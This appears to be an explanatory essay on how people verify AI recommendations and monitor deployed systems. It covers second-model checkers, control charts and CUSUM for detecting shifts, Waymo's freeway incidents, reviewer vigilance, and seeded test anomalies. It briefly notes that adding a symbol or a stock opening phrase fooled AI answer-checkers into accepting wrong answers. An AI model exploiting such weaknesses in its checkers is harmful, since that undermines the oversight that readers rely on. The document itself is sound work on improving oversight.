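For most medical decisions, a reviewer can catch some errors but can't confirm that a recommendation is the best one. Suppose an AI system recommends an unusual drug for a patient with a rare immune disease and weak kidneys. Her doctor has never prescribed it for that disease, but he can check that the dose is in milligrams and not grams, that it is low enough for weak kidneys, and that the drug is safe with her other medicines. He can also read the cited trials to see whether they included patients like her. If the recommendation passes all these checks, it is probably not dangerous, but the usual drug might still be better. Even if she recovers, nobody will know whether she would have recovered on the usual drug.

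Engineers could formalise part of this decision, for example by proving that the software never recommends more than a certain dose. Whether that limit suits this patient is still a medical question. Kallel and El Louadi argue that better tools can't completely close the gap between a formal rule and an informal aim. A machine can check that the two match only after someone writes the aim in formal terms, and someone then has to judge whether that version is right.

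If the doctor can't find a specific problem, his decision depends largely on how well the system has done for similar patients. That record is useful only if someone has measured it, and for a rare disease there may be too few patients to tell.

### Second models and panels

A second model can find errors that people and other models miss. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes OSVerify, in which one part proposes possible errors and another decides whether each is real and serious enough to matter. The researchers expected this to work because judging one alleged mistake should be easier than searching a whole solution for mistakes. OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it examined. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that experts confirmed the mistakes, though the preprints' main conclusions still held.

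Asking similar models repeatedly seems less useful. The *Notes* also describe an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, which had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude and OpenAI models found nothing wrong with an early draft, but OSVerify then found an error. If each round had had an independent 30% chance of finding it, all twelve would have missed it only about 1% of the time. More likely, the models shared a blind spot. However, these individual successes don't show how often OSVerify raises false alarms.

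False alarms can be a serious problem. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a test in which a language model checked answers to mathematics problems and rejected 66% of the wrong ones and 16% of the right ones. At those rates, if it checked 1,000 answers from a system that is wrong 2% of the time, it would catch about 13 of the 20 errors and reject about 160 right answers. Some checkers are also easy to fool. Adding a single symbol or a stock opening phrase made several older models accept many more wrong answers.

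Combining different models helps even in fields without formal proofs. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30, but together the systems found 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which also add up when a reviewer combines several systems.

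Panels of experts can do this job, though more slowly. The First Proof project tests AI on research problems whose solutions mathematicians have kept unpublished. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), four AI systems attempted ten problems, and at least two specialists reviewed each attempt. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 16 of these proofs, of which only three were correct. The specialists found 24 errors in the other 13, not counting duplicate reports.

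With two reviewers, it is also possible to estimate how many errors both missed. If one finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with six in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about four probably remain. The true number is higher if they tend to overlook the same errors, as people with the same training might.

First Proof's reviewers were specialists, so its results don't show how well people with only part of the necessary knowledge would do. One way to use partial experts is to divide the work. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes how AI agents wrote a Lean proof of a theorem from quantum computing theory. One of the mathematicians behind the original theorem then joined the team to check the formal statement and every definition it relied on. For the patient with the rare disease, a pharmacist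 could check the dose and a statistician could check the trials, but someone would still have to decide whether the trials apply to her.

A second model could help such a panel by flagging specific possible errors for the right person to judge. The panel should check each one against the original document before accepting it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an apparent error in one of OpenAI's proofs that arose because software dropped a bar over a symbol when extracting the text from a PDF. People could also check the output against a list of what it should contain, such as a trial's comparison group or the number of patients who dropped out. This might catch some omissions that all of Litvak's systems missed, though his study didn't test this.

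## Noticing that circumstances have changed

A panel can check one difficult answer thoroughly and still not notice that this month's patients differ from last year's. Suppose five doctors share 500 chest X-rays a day, and a detector usually flags 4% of them as unfamiliar, so each doctor gets about four flagged images a day. If the rate rises to 6%, each gets about six. But a doctor already gets six or more on about one ordinary day in five, so nobody has much reason to be suspicious. If the rate rises gradually over several months, the number a doctor considers normal will probably rise with it.

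Changes like this are common. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of models on 32 datasets from four industries, in which 91% of the models got worse over time.

The most direct way to notice a change would be to count the system's errors, but the right answers often arrive late. A bank may wait a year to learn whether a borrower repays, and a cancer that screening missed may not be found until the next appointment. If confirmed diagnoses take 30 days to come back, the X-ray software will have handled 15,000 images after the change before the first of those diagnoses arrives.

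The hospital can get some answers sooner by having a specialist read 50 random images a day. But if the software's error rate doubled from 2% to 4%, she would find about two errors a day instead of one, and it would take about ten days before chance became an unlikely explanation. Monitoring something available immediately, such as the flag rate, is quicker.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

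Factories have long used control charts to notice when a process changes. Someone plots a daily figure and investigates if it falls outside limits, usually three standard deviations either side of the normal average. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases a day, the standard deviation is

σ = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With a flag rate of 4% and 500 images a day, σ is about 0.88 percentage points, so the upper limit is about 6.6%. If the true rate rises to 6%, the daily rate will still be below the limit on about three days in four.

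A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses that would be unremarkable on any one day. Write *xᵢ* for the flag rate on day *i* and μ for the normal rate. The running total is

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ − k),

and the alarm goes off when it exceeds a threshold *h*. The allowance *k* is an amount subtracted each day so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. A common choice is half the size of the rise that the hospital wants to catch. Here that is one percentage point, and a threshold of five standard deviations is about 4.4 points. A second total can look for falls in the same way.

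Here is how the first five days after the change might go:

| Day | Images flagged | Flag rate | Excess over 5% | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 6.2% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 27 | 5.4% | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 33 | 6.6% | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 29 | 5.8% | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 6.4% | 1.4 | 5.4 |

No single day goes over the daily limit, but the running total passes 4.4 on the fifth day, which is about how long it takes on average.

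The daily limit has about a one-in-four chance of catching the rise each day, so it takes four days on average, slightly less than the cumulative sum. But it also gives a false alarm about once every 15 months, whereas this cumulative sum would give one less than once a century. Lowering the cumulative sum's threshold to 2.5 standard deviations would catch the rise in about three days, with no more false alarms than the daily limit.

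The cumulative sum has a bigger advantage when the change is smaller. If the flag rate rises only to 5%, the daily limit takes about three weeks on average to detect it. A cumulative sum with an allowance of half a point and the original threshold takes about nine days, and still raises fewer false alarms.

These figures assume that every day is alike and that the images are independent. Hospitals have quiet weekends and flu seasons, so each hospital should set the limits from its own past data, and it may be better to compare Mondays with other Mondays.

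### A test on radiology images

Zamzmi and colleagues, several of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration, tried both methods on simulated streams of medical images. They scored each image by how closely its features matched the average of the training images, then averaged the scores for each day. Each simulation ran for 60 days with 100 images a day, and the share of unfamiliar images rose on day 31.

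In the first simulation, the familiar images were CT slices that cut across the body, and the unfamiliar ones were slices taken in other directions. The unfamiliar slices made up at most 1% of images in the first month and 3 to 5% in the second. The cumulative sum raised an alarm two days after the change. The daily chart raised one on day 34, but most later days fell within its limits, so someone might have dismissed the alarm as a fluke.

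In the second simulation, images that weren't chest X-rays rose from at most 1% to between 2 and 4%. The cumulative sum detected this increase on the day it happened. The daily chart was less effective because it averaged two or three strange images with nearly 100 ordinary ones, even though the same method was very good at recognising these images one at a time. Zamzmi and colleagues mention an additional rule that might have helped. It raises an alarm when two out of three consecutive days are more than two standard deviations from the average. In the table above, that rule would have raised an alarm on day 3, but adding it also means more false alarms.

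The third simulation added children's X-rays to a stream of adult ones. The cumulative sum detected the change quickly, but it had also raised false alarms beforehand. The single-image detector caught 85% of the children's X-rays and wrongly flagged 15% of the adult ones. If children's X-rays rose from 0.5% to 4% of 100 daily images, a doctor who looked only at the flags would see about 18 a day instead of 15, and could easily miss the increase.

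These results are encouraging, but the changes were sudden, and the researchers chose when they happened. A gradual change would be harder to catch. Zamzmi and colleagues also consider it an advantage that control limits can adjust to new data, but limits that keep adjusting may shift with a slow change and fail to flag it. It is safer to set the limits using data from a period when someone had checked that the system worked, and to reset them only after checking again.

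An alarm also doesn't show what caused the change. Zamzmi and colleagues warn that even in the third simulation, it would be wrong to conclude from the chart alone that the patients had become younger. A different hospital site or a new way of taking the images could have the same effect.

### Testing whether a shift is harmful

Some changes don't matter. The method Zamzmi and colleagues used flagged 85% of chest X-rays from a hospital in Spain after learning from American ones. Software trained on the American images might read the Spanish ones worse or just as well.

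Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, propose a test called Detectron that looks for harmful changes without needing the right answers. The idea is that if the training data determine the answers to the new cases, another classifier that learned equally well from those data shouldn't be able to give very different answers.

Suppose a hospital has 20 images from a new X-ray machine. The engineers train a rival classifier, of the same type as the original and on the same training images. It has to do as well as the original on familiar images, but training also rewards it for contradicting the original on the 20 new ones. With *N* possible answers, its penalty on a new image *x* is

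−(1/(N − 1)) · Σ log g_c(x),

where g_c(x) is the probability that the rival gives to answer *c*, and the sum covers every answer except the original's. The penalty is low when the rival spreads its probability over the other answers. With two labels, this just means choosing the other one.

The engineers multiply this penalty by 1/(20 + 1), so contradicting the original on all 20 new images counts for less than getting one additional familiar image right. The rival therefore contradicts the original only where it can do so without getting more familiar images wrong. The engineers then train more rivals, each of which focuses on the new images that no earlier rival has contradicted the original on. They repeat the process with 20 fresh images from the old machine. If the rivals contradict the original on 14 of the new machine's images and only three of the old machine's, the original probably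 can't be trusted on the new machine.

Ginsberg and colleagues report that Detectron outperformed earlier methods, especially with as few as ten new cases. One earlier method needed about 200 images to detect artificial changes such as cropping and rotation. With a method that needs only a small sample, the hospital could test a new machine before using it on many patients.

Detectron shows that the software's answers are poorly supported, but not how many are wrong. Running it requires the training data and the ability to train new classifiers, so a hospital that bought its software would usually need the vendor's help.

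It also can't detect every kind of change. Ginsberg and colleagues point out that without the right answers, only a change in the inputs can be identified. Concept shift, such as when a new virus causes familiar shadows on the lung, will therefore go undetected unless someone knows about the virus.

### What people know before the data do

People often hear about a change before it affects a single case. For the X-ray software, they might learn of changes like these:

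| Change | Who may know first | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| A new X-ray machine | Purchasing staff, radiographers | Images sharper than the training images |
| New codes in patient records | Records staff | Information missing from the software's input |
| A law letting pharmacists order X-rays | Legal staff | More patients who are only mildly ill |
| A strike | Managers, unions | Only urgent cases, so pneumonia is more common |
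| An epidemic | Emergency doctors | Familiar shadows with a new cause |

Some changes are scheduled in advance. American hospitals switched to a new set of diagnosis codes on 1 October 2015, a date the government had confirmed more than a year earlier. A control chart could not have warned of this beforehand, because the data had not changed yet. Someone who knew the date could have tested a model on records with the new codes before the switch.

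One example of an unplanned change involves a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan's hospital used the model, made by Epic, a large supplier of medical record systems, to alert staff to patients who might have sepsis. In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the hospital paused the alerts after nurses raised concerns that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) later reported that daily alerts across the 24 hospitals had risen by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, and that the share of patients who triggered an alert had risen from 9% to 21%.

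The nurses noticed the change without any outcome data because the alerts interrupted their work. But a control chart would also have caught it on the first day, since a rise from 9% to 21% in a hospital with 500 patients is more than nine standard deviations. The staff's advantage over a chart was that they knew about the pandemic and could guess why the alerts had increased. The increase doesn't prove that the model had become less accurate, because many Covid patients really were dangerously ill.

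The nurses might not have noticed if the model had started missing patients instead of raising too many alerts, because the change would not have interrupted their work. Warnings from people are useful but are a poor substitute for monitoring, so it makes sense to have both.

### Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes

In 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that were closed for construction. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026) describes more than a dozen incidents in California and Arizona from early April, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs. In May, one passenger noticed the problem straight away. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), he said the car went through the cones and then sped up.

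Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May, updated its software and resumed them in late July, but the problem came back. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises a federal recall notice that lists at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software again on 6 November, but according to Wilkins, three more cars entered coned-off lanes a few days later.

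The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) also describes three cars entering an active construction closure, on US Route 101 near Burlingame, but dates this to 5 November. If these are the same three cars, one of the dates is wrong, and it isn't clear whether the second update failed or the cars didn't have it yet. Nobody was hurt and the cars didn't hit anything.

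On 6 November, highway patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco to clear debris from the road when a Waymo car moved towards a gap between their vehicles. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* reports that several officers blocked its path with their patrol cars, and that it then returned to the line of stopped traffic. The officers had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

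The cars evidently detected enough to keep driving without hitting anything, but not that the lanes were closed or that the police wanted everyone to stop. On Interstate 280, the police saw what was happening and dealt with it on the spot. Waymo has staff who can help a car remotely, but they didn't prevent the problem in either case, and it is unclear what they noticed. In their statements to reporters, Waymo, the highway patrol and California's Department of Motor Vehicles didn't mention the staff responding.

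The two incidents call for different precautions. Road crews plan most construction closures, including those covered by the earlier recall, so somebody knew about those before any car arrived. A reliable, current list of closed lanes would let the cars avoid them without recognising the cones. Nobody could have listed the debris in advance, so the cars have to recognise what the police are doing, or the police need a quick way to reach someone who can stop the car.

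California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo paused freeway driving in its other markets. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over cars entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. According to the dates in the recall notice, cars had started entering closed lanes again about six weeks before California's ban. A rule suspending freeway driving after one entry into a closed lane, until someone had investigated, would have taken the cars off freeways at the start of October.

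### Who can suspend the system

An organisation needs to decide all this before anything goes wrong. It should start by naming one person responsible for noticing changes, with a deputy for nights and holidays. That person needs time for the job and shouldn't have targets that depend on the system staying on.

Her main tool is a register of known changes. Anyone should be able to add to it, including nurses, radiographers and records staff. Each entry needs the date of the change, who reported it, which systems it might affect and what she decided to do. The register also helps to explain alarms. If the flag rate starts climbing on the 14th and the new X-ray machine went into use on the 13th, she can check the machine first.

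She also needs fixed triggers for retesting the system, so that retesting doesn't depend on her mood or workload. Reasonable triggers for the X-ray software would be a planned change to the images or records, an alarm from the cumulative sum, and several reviewers giving the same new reason within one week for overriding the software. Where possible, she should retest before a planned change takes effect.

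A retest can be fairly small if the aim is to catch serious failures. Suppose the software is normally wrong 2% of the time, and a specialist checks its answers on 200 images from the new machine. The hospital would expect about four errors, and could suspend the software for that machine if there are ten or more. If the error rate hasn't changed, the chance of that many errors is under 1%. If the rate has risen to 8%, the test has about a 95% chance of catching it. But if the rate has only doubled to 4%, the chance is just 28%, so passing the test doesn't mean monitoring can stop.

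The named person must be able to suspend the system without waiting for a committee. The vendor and managers can argue with her afterwards. But turning the software off completely may do more harm than good. If it is 92% accurate on the new machine's images and the doctors who would replace it are 80% accurate, patients are better off with the software. She could instead send only those images to a specialist who is right 95% of the time, and leave the software running for the rest. California did something similar when it barred Waymo from freeways but not from ordinary streets.

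Restarting a system should be harder than suspending it. Waymo had more of the same incidents after its first software update, so a new version isn't enough evidence that the problem is gone. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the company must now provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to the state's freeways. A hospital could likewise require the system to pass a retest on the images that caused the trouble, and have someone other than the vendor check the results.

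## Keeping reviewers alert and measuring what they catch

An organisation must rely on its reviewers for many of the warnings that lead it to retest or suspend a system, but a good system gives them very little practice at noticing problems. Suppose a doctor looks at 100 chest X-rays a day and one in 1,000 is anomalous. She sees an anomaly about once every two weeks. If the developers then fix nine tenths of the causes, she sees one about every five months, probably of a kind nobody foresaw.

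A reviewer might miss an anomaly because her attention has faded during the shift, because she now requires more evidence before flagging anything, or because she trusts the software too much. Her manager sees only that she missed it, but the right remedy depends on the cause.

### Why people miss rare anomalies

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer for two hours as it moved around a blank dial in equal steps, and to press a key whenever it took a double step. Their accuracy fell by roughly 10 to 15% within the first half hour and declined more slowly after that. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge cited this work as proof that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a source for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Mackworth's volunteers still noticed most of the double steps at the end, so her claim is a little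 too strong. Bainbridge concluded that automatic alarms should take over the monitoring, and then asked who would notice if the alarms failed. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Mackworth's signals lasted only a moment, so anyone whose mind wandered had no second chance to see them. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Fading attention is therefore probably a bigger problem for someone supervising a moving car than for someone checking X-rays.

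People who search still images miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the best-known experiment, in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how often a target appeared. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons of this kind from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one (*g* = −1.80, interval −2.14 to −1.46), but their sensitivity hardly changed (*g* = 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. Most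 of the rare targets appeared in 2 to 5% of trials, far more often than a good system fails.

A higher threshold can be reasonable. Suppose a doctor with a d′ of 3 checks 10,000 images, ten of them anomalous. With a hit rate of 93%, she would catch about nine anomalies and raise about 640 false alarms. With a hit rate of 70%, she would catch seven and raise about 66. If a specialist spends ten minutes on each flag, the lower threshold takes about 95 extra hours and catches two more anomalies. That might be a good use of time if the anomalies are dangerous, but someone should make the comparison before telling reviewers to flag more.

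Trust builds up over a longer period. Bainbridge observed that operators stop monitoring a system properly once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes an account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 recruiters assessed 44 job applications. Those with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a poorer AI or none. A doctor who has seen the software get 5,000 images of adults right has good reason to expect it to get the next adult's image right, but very little evidence that it will get a four-year-old's right.

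If an organisation knows which cases were anomalous, it can work out which problem it has:

| Problem | Sign | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fading attention | The hit rate falls during a shift and recovers after a break | Shorter shifts |
| Higher threshold | Hits and false alarms are both low from the start of the shift | Making it easier to ask for a second look, adding seeded anomalies |
| Too much trust | The reviewer finds the anomaly when the software's answer is hidden, but not when she can see it | Answering first, studying the software's past errors |

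### The human-AI contracting paradox

A reviewer may also stop checking because the effort isn't worth it to her. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described the human-AI contracting paradox, in which paying someone to check an AI properly costs more as the AI becomes more reliable. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) gives a more general version.

The difficulty is that an employer can't see how hard a reviewer is concentrating, so it pays her for right answers instead. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong, and q(e) the chance that a reviewer who makes effort *e* corrects the error. The final answer is then right with probability

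1 − p(1 − q(e)).

If she earns *R* for each right answer, a little more effort raises her expected pay by R·p·q′(e) and costs her c′(e), where c(e) is the cost of effort. She increases her effort until the two are equal, so the employer has to set

R = c′(e) / (p · q′(e)).

Since *p* is in the denominator, halving the AI's error rate doubles the pay needed for the same effort.

For example, suppose a doctor would want at least $1 to check an image properly, and that checking gives her a 60% chance of correcting an error. If she doesn't check, she corrects nothing. She will check only if *R* × *p* × 0.6 is at least $1. *R* therefore has to be about $17 when the software is wrong 10% of the time, $83 at 2%, and $1,667 at 0.1%. The hospital would pay *R* for nearly every image, because nearly every answer would be right even if she didn't check.

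Suppose an error costs the hospital $10,000. Even if the software is wrong only 0.1% of the time, a proper check prevents an average of $6 of harm and takes $1 of the doctor's effort. Both could gain from the check, but the hospital won't pay $1,667 to prevent $6 of harm.

Cleverer pay schemes don't remove the problem. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final answers, the cost of maintaining any given level of effort grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, though it may grow much more slowly than 1/p. They assume the reviewer never has to pay money back. If the hospital could fine the doctor $1,667 for each error she let through, she would check every image, and her fines would average only about 67 cents an image. But even doing her best, she would miss 40% of the errors, and few people would accept a job on those terms. The model also leaves out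 her concern for patients and her fear of losing her licence, which give her other reasons to check.

According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, a rational organisation might respond by delaying better AI, accepting occasional failures with nobody checking, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The Initiative recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look.

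The cost of finding each error is an argument for reviewing only anomalies. Suppose the software is wrong on 0.1% of all images, and half of its errors occur in an easily recognised 1% of images. It is then wrong on 5% of the images in that group, so a doctor who checked only those would find errors at a cost of $33 each instead of $1,667. The other half of the errors would go unchecked, so the hospital would need to be able to tolerate them.

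### Do reviewers lose their skills?

An alert, well-paid reviewer can still be out of practice. Bainbridge warned that experienced operators who only monitor a machine may become inexperienced, and that they usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and they need more skill than usual. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual control.

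The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its arrival and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI arrived and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

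The detection rate may have dropped because doctors had grown used to waiting for the AI to mark polyps, but anything else that changed that winter could also explain it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't remove the drop, but the patients may have differed in other ways. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before it arrived. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become less careful even when they had help. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed.

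van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, argue that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, which is dangerous only if nobody maintains the skills needed when the AI fails. In a reply printed after the letter, the study's researchers describe their own work as hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials.

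A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
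|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after using AI differed significantly from its results before. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors who are used to AI assistance may do worse on days without it but recover once they stop using it altogether. The Norwegian trial also can't rule out a moderate decline in the experienced doctors' performance, and its results wouldn't show a decline limited to smaller polyps.

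The 2025 editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a third study, in which Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years. The doctors' detection without AI did not decline, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, and the research team included developers of the AI.

In all three studies, the doctors still carried out every colonoscopy themselves. A doctor who reviews only anomalies would stop reading most ordinary X-rays, so she could lose more skill than any of these doctors did.

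### Learning the exceptions without the routine work

Bainbridge thought the automated plants of her time were relying on former manual operators, whose skills later generations couldn't be expected to have. She argued that people learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing what happens, and that they forget most of what they learn only in a classroom. Similarly, a doctor needs to have seen many ordinary chest images before she can tell an odd one from normal variation. Many of the hotline staff in Allegheny County had gained this kind of experience before the scoring tool arrived.

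Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter about the Polish study, worry that trainees who look for the AI's markings instead of polyps may never learn to search as experts do. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found more polyps while they used AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, there was no sign that the improvement lasted. All of them had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so the results don't show what happens to people who start with AI.

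Until someone studies such people, it seems safest to start trainees on ordinary cases without software and tell them the right answer after each one. They can move on to anomalies once they know what normal cases look like. If one image in 1,000 were anomalous, a trainee who checked 100 images a day would see only about 25 anomalies a year. A teacher could show her that many past anomalies in an afternoon.

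She will still have to deal with anomalies that aren't in the collection. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for these, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. For the X-ray software, a trainee could practise checking whose image it is, comparing it with the patient's history and deciding whom to call. Bainbridge also noted the irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

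### Seeded anomalies

Airports in many countries have to use a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener spots it, she immediately learns that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly scores are too low have to take more training.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeds also help people find real targets. Students looked for rare letters among similar shapes. The researchers mixed in seeds, which were extra trials that always contained a target, and showed the students where it was after they answered. In one experiment, the students found 76% of the ordinary targets with seeds and 68% without them. False alarms didn't increase significantly.

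The benefit depended on what the researchers seeded. In another experiment, students searched for both Ts and Os. When every seed was the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye-tracking in a third experiment showed that seeds drew students' eyes towards shapes like the frequently seeded letter but didn't make them inspect more of the display. A hospital that seeds only knee X-rays should therefore not expect its doctors to get better at noticing X-rays of children's chests.

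The first experiment used many seeds, 50 for every 250 ordinary trials, which would mean 20 extra images a day for a doctor who checks 100. The benefit seems to come from making targets feel more common, so a hospital that adds one seed a day can measure its doctors' performance but probably won't improve it as much. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a 2016 study, found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

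Seeds could also get round the contracting paradox. Yin and colleagues suggest paying the reviewer a bonus *b* for each seeded error that she corrects. If a share *ρ* of cases are seeds, and the reviewer doesn't mind risk, her best effort satisfies

ρ · b · q′(e) = c′(e),

which doesn't depend on how often the AI makes real errors. In the earlier example, if 1% of the images were seeds, a bonus of $167 would be enough to make the doctor check. She would correct 60% of the seeds, so the bonuses would cost about $1 an image, however rare real errors became.

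Yin and colleagues tried this only in simulations that assume how reviewers respond to pay. Rewards seem to have some effect on real people. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that paying different amounts for different targets helped people find rare ones, though how common a target was mattered more than the reward. The simulations also have no false alarms. A real doctor could collect a bonus for every seed by flagging every image, so the hospital would have to account for her false-alarm rate.

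Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Reviewers should therefore know that there are seeds, and learn soon after each one that it was a test. The software also needs to remove every seed before it can affect a patient's records or treatment.

### Feedback, breaks and practice

Feedback can make the threshold problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found that people's thresholds rose more when they learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Feedback on seeds and on real anomalies discovered later is more useful because it shows reviewers what they missed.

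In some experiments, researchers exaggerated how many targets people had missed. Caruso and colleagues describe one with mammograms in which this led people to flag too much. Exaggerating misses would also be a bad idea in a real job, since reviewers who found out would have no reason to believe their true scores.

Many simpler remedies have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including making people answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. Showing people which parts of the image they hadn't looked at yet didn't help either, according to experiments that Becker and colleagues mention.

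Another approach is to have reviewers pick the most suspicious item instead of deciding whether a target is present. Becker and colleagues describe a study in which people picked the item most like the target in every display, and rare targets were no longer harder to find than common ones. The problem returned in a later study that also asked whether the chosen item really was a target. A hospital could ask doctors to pick the strangest image in every 100 and automatically send it to a specialist, which would mean 100 second looks for every 10,000 images. This would be worth a trial, since the experiments compared items within one display, not separate cases.

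Because attention fades, half an hour is a reasonable first limit on shifts for people who watch a live system. People who check still images may not need such short shifts, so their employer should compare hit rates at the start and end of a shift. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 80% to 70%, the employer would need about 290 seeded anomalies in each period, which is practical only if it pools the results of many reviewers.

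Bainbridge suggested maintaining operators' skills by letting them control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. Neither gives evidence of how much practice is enough. A doctor who spent half an hour a day on randomly chosen X-rays, at two minutes each, would read about 3,750 a year. If she recorded her own answer before seeing the software's, her patients would still benefit from the software and she would get feedback on disagreements. She might also find errors that no detector had flagged.

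### How many anomalies does a test need?

The number of anomalies needed to estimate a hit rate *h* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, is about

n = 1.96² · h(1 − h) / m².

The number of anomalies needed is largest when the hit rate, *h*, is 50%, so an organisation that doesn't know its hit rate in advance should plan for 50%. For a margin of error of ten percentage points, it needs 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 anomalies. For a margin of five points, it needs 384.

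If one image in 1,000 is faulty, it takes about 96,000 ordinary images to find 96 faults. A doctor who checks 100 images a day would need nearly four years to see that many, and by then the software would probably have changed. Someone would also have to recheck every image she passed to find the faults she missed. If the hospital instead seeds one known fault a day among her images, she will have seen 96 in about five months. Pooling results from ten doctors would give an estimate of their average hit rate in two weeks.

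A smaller test can still identify very good and very bad results. If the doctor catches 30 seeds in a row, her hit rate on seeds like those is probably above 90%. If she misses ten of the first 30, it is almost certainly below 90%, and the test can end without the other 66.

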